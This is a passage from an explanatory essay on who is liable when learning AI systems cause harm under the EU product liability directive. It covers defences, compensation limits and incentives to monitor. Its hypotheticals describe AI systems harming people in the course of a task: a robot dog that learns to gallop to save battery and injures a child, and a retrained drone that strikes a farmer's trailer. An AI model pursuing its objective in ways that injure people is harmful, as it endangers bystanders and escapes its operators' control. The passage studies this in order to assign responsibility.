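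According to the recitals of the EU directive, which explain its rules but are not binding, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If continuous learning substantially modifies a product under safety laws such as the AI Act, the product should be treated as placed on the market again at the time of the change.

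In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that it can save battery power by galloping, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks why the manufacturer should be responsible. Under the directive, the parents would need to show that the robot was less safe than people have a right to expect and that the defect injured their child, but they would not have to answer Matthias's question. If technical complexity made this proof excessively difficult, they would only have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it.

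The manufacturer would also have a defence if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. This resembles the responsibility gap but is narrower, because the European Union judges the defence by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. If a few weeks of watching robots learn in test apartments would have revealed the galloping, the defence would probably fail. Member states can also keep existing laws that exclude the defence entirely or for particular kinds of product.

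Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy. The shop could not use it to recover the money it lost on needless refunds. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same limit for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its agent causes. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, which could matter for agents that people download and run themselves.

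People with other losses have to rely on contracts or on national laws, which often require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left. In late October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring liability rules back.

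The farmer's family would find it much harder to get compensation than the parents of the injured child. The directive has no general exception for weapons, but the drone's maker could argue that the army's overnight program had taken the recogniser out of the maker's control. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the Protocol may have to pay compensation. But if the attack was an honest and reasonable mistake, it may not have been a violation, and the family might have to depend on a voluntary payment.

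### Liability without control

Product liability law uses "control" in a much weaker sense than philosophers do. A manufacturer that can send updates to a million robot dogs controls them all under the directive, even if nobody at the company knows what any of them has learned. That ability is a good reason to make the manufacturer pay for injuries, but it doesn't satisfy the tracing condition.

People can also influence what a system learns without being liable for it. An analyst who keeps marking covered vehicles as military affects what the drone attacks, but will probably never have to answer for it.

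Liability can still encourage people to keep control. Suppose a monthly test of the robot dogs costs €5,000 and lowers the chance of a €1 million claim by one percentage point. The test saves an average of €10,000 in claims, so a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has good reason to run it. If only a quarter of victims could prove their claims, the test would save €2,500, and the manufacturer might skip it. Rules that make defects easier to prove can therefore lead to better monitoring as well as fairer compensation.

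This works less well against companies that can outlast their opponents in court. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

An early approval can settle who is liable for whatever a system learns to do. A law or contract can name the company that will pay, and a senior officer could promise before the drone's first flight to answer for everything it does. The farmer's family could then hold that officer to account, and punishing the officer would be fairer than punishing one who had never agreed to be responsible. But the approval would not by itself give anyone control over the drone after 100 sorties. The officer would still need to find out what it had learned and be able to ground it before it came across another trailer.
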